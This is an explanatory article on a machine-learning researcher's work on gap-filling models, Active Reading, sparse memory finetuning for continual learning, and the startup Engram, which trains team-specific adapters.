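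Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) also question the objective itself. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, they point out that the next observation may not reveal what the agent needs to know to make its decision. In their method, the agent first states what it needs to understand, then learns from evidence gathered across many past runs. They found this more effective than predicting the next observation. Size is also a problem in realistic environments, though it wasn't in a three-room grid. As *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) explains, the full state of a realistic environment may not fit in a prompt, so the simulator has to guess from an incomplete description.

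### Two collaborations on filling gaps

Before Dynalang, Lin contributed to two models that learn by filling in missing parts of a sequence. They can use the context on both sides of a gap, unlike a model that only predicts forwards.

She was third of eleven authors on *UniMASK*, by Carroll, Paradise and colleagues (2022), which was an oral at NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference. *UniMASK* represents an agent's behaviour as a row of situations and actions (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, s₃, a₃). If a₃ is missing, the model has to imitate the agent by predicting its next action. If the final situation is also visible, the model has to work out how to reach it. If the beginning is missing, it has to infer what happened earlier. Researchers usually trained a separate model for each task, but Carroll and colleagues trained a single model on rows with random gaps. Ten steps allow about two million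 patterns of gaps, so the model was rarely trained on the exact pattern it was tested on.

In a maze task where the model had to produce high-scoring behaviour and was given the last five steps, this general model earned an average reward of 2.20, compared with 2.64 for a model trained only for that task. After fine-tuning on the task, the general model earned 2.73, which suggests that the broad training was most useful as preparation. The fine-tuned model lost its advantage over other designs when the models were given ten steps, earning 2.61 while a GPT-like model, which reads only from left to right, earned 2.73.

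*InCoder* (Fried, Aghajanyan and colleagues, 2022) introduced a model for writing and editing code. Lin was third of its ten authors, and Daniel Fried had worked with her on inferring rewards. Most code models at the time wrote from start to finish, but programmers spend much of their time changing the middle of a file. To train InCoder, the researchers cut random passages out of files, left a marker in each gap and moved the missing passages to the end. The model still reads from left to right, but it sees the code on both sides of a gap before it writes the missing passage.

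They tested it by removing single lines from short Python programs and running the completed programs. InCoder's versions passed all the tests 69.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% when the same model could see only the code before the gap. OpenAI developed a similar training method at about the same time and evaluated it on the same gap-filling tasks. *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* (2026) still used the single-line test four years later.

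## Research at Meta on continual learning, and the company Engram

Lin's later research is about how language models could keep learning after their training ends, which InCoder, like most language models, did not do. She began this research as a visiting researcher at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. Two papers from 2025 list her affiliations as FAIR and Berkeley.

Continual learning means that a model learns new things after its initial training without losing earlier abilities. Lilt's software had done a narrow version of this by adapting to an individual translator's choices. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on new data makes it lose earlier abilities. The same weights serve many purposes, so an update that teaches a model a company's holiday policy can also damage its arithmetic.

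One partial remedy is to replay old training material alongside the new, but the amount to replay keeps growing. Another is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares LoRA to putting a sticky note in a cookbook.

The first of Lin's two papers on continual learning was about reliably adding facts to a model, and the second was about preserving what the model had already learned.

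### Active Reading

A model that trains on the same document repeatedly tends to memorise the wording without being able to use the facts. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had the model write its own study material instead.

Suppose the document lists the winners of a scientific award. In the first stage, the model generates ways to study the document, such as making a timeline, writing quiz questions or connecting each winner to their research. In the second stage, the model carries out each idea separately, and the researchers train it on the results. The 2010 winner's name, which appeared once in the original, now appears in many different sentences, so memorising one of them is no longer enough.

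The researchers tried two prompts. One asked the model for general study strategies. The other described the kind of test the model would be given and had it make up some questions first.

They tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, using two sets of questions. SimpleWikiQA has 3,449 obscure questions with answers in Wikipedia, and FinanceBench has questions about companies' financial filings. For both, the model studied the source documents, then answered the questions without seeing them.

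| What the model trained on | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing new | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| The documents themselves, repeated | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading, general prompt | 63.3% | 26.8% |
| Active Reading, test-specific prompt | 66.3% | 25.2% |
| Nothing new, but with the right document supplied | 65.9% | 44.4% |

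On the Wikipedia questions, a model trained on the pages with Active Reading did as well as one given the pages in its prompt. It did much worse on FinanceBench, because many of the questions require reasoning as well as recall. A larger model given the right document scored 90.6% on the Wikipedia questions and 57.4% on FinanceBench, so a good search system would still have beaten Active Reading on both tests.

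Lin and colleagues suspected that Active Reading did better because its texts were more varied, repeating one another less. Coverage doesn't explain the difference, since the generated questions and answers covered slightly more of the test answers than the Active Reading material did. Better writing doesn't explain it either, since the small model scored 62.3% with study texts written by a model with 70 billion weights, less than it had with its own.

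The documents for SimpleWikiQA are only about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When the researchers added 16 times as many documents, the model recalled far fewer of the facts it needed. Its mistakes were still plausible. For example, one version named Geoffrey Hinton as the 2010 recipient of the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, which he won in a different year. Raising the learning rate (making larger changes to the weights at each step) and adding much more general text to the training mix restored the scores, though the researchers couldn't explain why the general text helped.

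They then applied this recipe to all six million Wikipedia articles, producing a trillion tokens of study material and a model called WikiExpert. It scored 23.5% on the full SimpleQA test, compared with 7.3% for the original model and 17.1% for a Llama model about 50 times its size. WikiExpert beat much larger models only on SimpleQA, although the paper presents it as beating them on factual questions. On two tests of better-known facts, it gained 2.2 and 4.2 points and stayed behind every larger model in the comparison.

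WikiExpert was trained on eight trillion tokens, half of them general text. That much training may be reasonable for building a new model, but it is impractical for teaching an existing one about events at work that morning.

### Changing a few memory slots

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried to make such small updates safe. In an ordinary language model, each word passes through large blocks of weights that every other word also uses. The researchers replaced one of these blocks with a memory layer, a table of a million slots from which the model reads only a few at a time. Each slot has a key, which the model uses to find it, and a value, which is what the slot contributes:

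I = the k slots whose keys best match q(x)

s = softmax(K_I · q(x))

y = s · V_I

Here x is the model's internal representation of the current token and its context, and q turns it into a query. K_I and V_I are the keys and values of the chosen slots. Softmax converts the match scores into weights that add up to 1, so y is a weighted average of the values. In the experiments, the model made four lookups per token and read 32 slots in each.

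Training every slot that a new fact touches still causes forgetting, because some of those slots help with grammar or other general matters. The researchers wanted to change only the slots specific to the new fact. They found them with TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to pick out the words that distinguish one document from others:

score(i) = [c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)] · log[(|B| + 1) / (n(i) + 1)]

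Here c(i) is the number of times the model reads slot i while processing the new text. B is a sample of 1,000 batches of pre-training text, and n(i) is the number of those batches in which the model reads slot i at least once.

One of the facts in the experiment was that the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp* is called Vienna. Two slots might each account for 0.2% of the reads when the model processes this fact. If the first also appears in 999 of the 1,000 background batches and the second in only nine, their logarithms are about 0.001 and 4.6, so the second slot scores about 4,600 times higher.

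Training then changes the values of the top-scoring slots (500 in the test on single facts) and leaves everything else unchanged. The model will rarely read the slots that now hold the cat's name when it answers a question about fractions, so its answer should stay much the same. The test may not have needed all 500. The question about the cat and the various phrasings of the fact had 169 slots in common, and changing 25 was enough for the model to answer correctly.

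### What the 11% figure measures

The main test used a model with 1.3 billion weights. The researchers taught it 1,000 facts from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, one at a time, filling each training batch with paraphrases of a single fact. They then checked how well it could still answer NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions not used in this training. Its F-score on NaturalQuestions fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, which can change any weight, by 71% with LoRA, and by 11% with sparse memory finetuning. The model learned the new facts just as well with sparse memory finetuning as with the other two methods.

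These are relative drops from a low starting point. The paper's appendix suggests that the ordinary model began with an F-score of about 0.14 out of 1, so its score could not fall far in absolute terms.

The results also depended on the optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into changes to the weights. The researchers used the optimizer that worked best for each method, which was AdamW for full fine-tuning and LoRA, and the simpler SGD for the memory layer. With SGD, LoRA forgot much less, ending at 0.09 on NaturalQuestions in the run where it learned the most, but its score on the new facts reached only 0.58, against more than 0.7 for the memory layer. The memory layer still forgot the least when all three methods used AdamW, so the optimizer affected only the size of its advantage.

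In a second test, the model read 1,824 passages from Wikipedia, one at a time, along with variations on each from Active Reading. All three methods could reach the same score on questions about the passages, and the memory layer again led to less forgetting.

The comparison did not include replay, which Lin and colleagues considered too inefficient for a lifetime of learning. They acknowledged that search is the natural solution for factual questions today. They were more interested in skills such as coding, where a model should learn from its mistakes and not just look up old attempts, but they hadn't tested that.

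### Lin's post and later work

Lin set out the wider argument in a blog post, *The Continual Learning Problem*, which was online by 25 October 2025. She divides continual learning into two problems, generalisation and integration.

Generalisation means taking the right lesson from an experience. A model that reads "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" should learn something about a person and a place, not that the word "Hawaii" tends to follow "born in". Paraphrases and Active Reading help with facts, but it is much less clear what an agent should learn from failing at a coding problem.

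Integration means fitting new knowledge into what the model already knows. Lin prefers this word to "forgetting" because a model should discard some old knowledge. For instance, it should stop naming Obama as the current president. If developers only add new parts to a model, it will hold both the old answer and the new one, with no obvious way to choose between them.

Lin wrote that the paper raised more questions than it answered. She expected memory layers to work even better in larger models, though this had not been tested, and called for better benchmarks. She also suggested adding a memory pool to an existing model, because her method required a model trained with a memory layer from the start.

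*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to models that had already been trained. The models learned quickly and forgot little, whereas full fine-tuning taught them less and badly damaged their ability to solve school maths problems. A new way of scoring the memory slots protected old knowledge better when the new data gave only a weak signal. These results are good support for Lin's idea, although the new material again consisted of factual questions.

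Forgetting may also be less complete than the scores suggest. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* discusses evidence that old knowledge often survives inside a network and that retraining only the final layers can recover much of it. The model may therefore have kept some of the knowledge, even though the 89% drop shows that it could no longer produce the answers. The user gets a wrong answer either way, but if the knowledge remains, a developer might be able to repair the model with little retraining.

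### Engram and its models for teams

Engram came out of stealth on 23 June 2026 with $98 million in funding. Its three early partners were Microsoft, the workplace software company Notion and the legal AI company Harvey. Quartz (2026) said it was eight months old, which would put its founding around October 2025, when the sparse memory paper appeared. It had 13 employees and a valuation of $600 million, according to Calcalist's *AI startup Engram raises $98 million at $600 million valuation*.

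Dan Biderman, a neuroscientist by training, is Engram's chief executive, and Sabri Eyuboglu is its chief technology officer. According to General Catalyst's *Our Investment in Engram* (2026), they met in Chris Ré's laboratory at Stanford. The other co-founders are Ré, Lin, Jack Morris and Scott Linderman. AI Engineer lists Lin only as a co-founder. Her research helped attract investment. Amplify Partners, one of the investors, came across the sparse memory paper while looking for ways to update a model's weights.

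Lin and Biderman explained the product in a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Memory and Continual Learning*. Sequoia is an investor in Engram, though its hosts asked some hard questions. Engram starts with an existing model, usually one with public weights, because it needs access to the weights. It turns a team's documents, conversations and feedback into training material, then trains an adapter (a small add-on to the model, such as a LoRA) for that team. The adapted model should be able to answer questions about how the team runs its hiring, for example, without reading the files each time.

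In Lin's earlier test, training with LoRA had cut the model's score on NaturalQuestions by 71%. Separate adapters limit the damage, because the original model stays intact and Engram can remove an adapter that goes wrong. But a team's adapter has to keep changing as the team's work changes, and it can then lose what it learned earlier. Lin had written in her post that real work doesn't come in neat tasks, which makes it hard to know when to update an adapter and when to add another.

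The company's main selling point is lower cost. Kleiner Perkins, another investor, writes that Engram's models match or outperform the leading systems with "as little as 1 to 10% of the tokens". Biderman said in the interview that a trained model could sometimes answer in 100 tokens where the best general models would use 100,000. These figures come from Engram and its backers, not from independent tests. They also cover only the tokens used to answer, not the cost of training, which pays off only if people ask enough questions before the information changes.

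### Why not just look it up?

Sonya Huang, one of the hosts, asked why a model should memorise facts when it could look them up. Lin replied that thinking builds on what one already knows, and that a model can't reason very far if it has to stop and search for basic facts. She doubted that anyone could cleanly separate facts from skills.

Some developers are moving towards partly separating reasoning from stored knowledge. *Qwen4’s 35B is really about 55B* (Kellogg, 2026) describes a new Alibaba model that keeps 20.5 billion of its weights in a lookup table outside the main network. The last two or three tokens determine which rows it reads. Kellogg sees this as a step towards a small reasoning core with obscure knowledge stored elsewhere. The table still consists of trained weights, so the design is closer to Lin's memory layer than to a search engine. It follows a DeepSeek method called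 Engram, which is unrelated to the company.

Lin agreed that a model shouldn't remember everything. She complained that academic benchmarks test facts that waste a model's capacity, such as the length of a bridge in an African country. SimpleWikiQA, where Active Reading had its best results, is full of similarly obscure facts. Her Meta papers therefore show that a model can absorb facts from documents, but give little evidence of whether it can pick out the ones a team will need.

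Huang also asked whether caching, which saves the model's processed version of a document for reuse, would solve the problem of agents rereading the same files. "To some extent, yeah," Lin said, but she argued that searches miss connections nobody thinks to look for. For example, someone who knows a company well might hear about a colleague's project and remember a related one from last year. Lin said that such associations "can only happen in weights".

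That is a plausible advantage of training, but "only" is too strong without a test. A capable agent that ran searches on its own initiative whenever a new project came up might find the same connection. Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, reports that agents searching their own raw logs did best on all the major memory benchmarks, and improved as the underlying models did. Compressing the logs beforehand didn't help strong models. Kumar was writing for Hatchery, a vendor with an interest in the answer, and a benchmark with set questions can't easily test whether an agent finds a connection that nobody asked about. Even so, the result suggests that better general models could reduce the need for Engram's training.

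Both founders wanted to keep search. Biderman said that how to divide knowledge between weights and outside storage was an unsolved problem. His examples were a hotel room number from last year, which belongs on paper, and the password to one's home, which is worth remembering for a few years. He also conceded that facts that change constantly are hard to train into weights. Much of what a company knows changes this way, and correcting a line in a shared document is far easier than correcting a model.

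The other host, Shaun Maguire, asked why the big AI companies wouldn't build this themselves. Lin answered that they want one model that is good at everything, while much of what people want a model to learn is private, or contradictory because two companies may do the same task in different ways. She imagined everyone having their own model. She also wanted memories from different parts of a person's life kept separate, and joked about an assistant recommending bed sheets because she had trained a model on a GPU the week before.

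### Engram's research in November 2026

Engram has since published *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), in which researchers used reinforcement learning to train models to use a fixed set of good notes. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points across three workspaces, and the trained models beat leading general models that had the same notes. The improvement lasted when the notes changed.

This suggests a way to handle changing facts. The details stay in notes that anyone can edit, and the model is trained to choose which note to open and when to check the original document. This is a more modest use of training than putting a team's knowledge into the weights, and perhaps more durable. But Engram ran the tests itself, on workspaces it chose.

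Three weeks later, Engram's *Predicting LoRA size for any dataset* (2026) addressed a practical question about storing knowledge in weights, namely how large an adapter has to be. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W:

W′ = W + BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. If W is 2,048 by 2,048, it contains about 4.2 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 6 contains 24,576. A higher rank gives the adapter more capacity but makes it slower and more expensive to run, which matters to a company that trains an adapter for every customer.

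Engram measures the training data in bits, according to how surprising the original model finds it:

bits(x) = −Σᵢ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎)

Here p is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit to encode, and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. "Paris" takes almost no bits after "the capital of France is", but the name of a company's new payroll manager takes many more. An adapter is large enough if it can hold the total number of bits.

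To measure how much adapters can store, the researchers trained them on artificial datasets of known size. In one example, a rank-6 adapter on a single layer stored 6.67 of 6.75 kilobytes. Higher-rank adapters stored more in total but less per trained parameter. Engram reports that its predictions also worked on real datasets, which would let it choose a rank in advance instead of trying several.

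The method measures how well a model can reproduce its training text. Lin had pointed out in her post that this is the easy part, since a model can memorise a passage and still be unable to use it. The right rank ensures that a team's documents will fit, but the model's ability to answer new questions about them still depends on the training material, which is the problem Active Reading was designed to solve.
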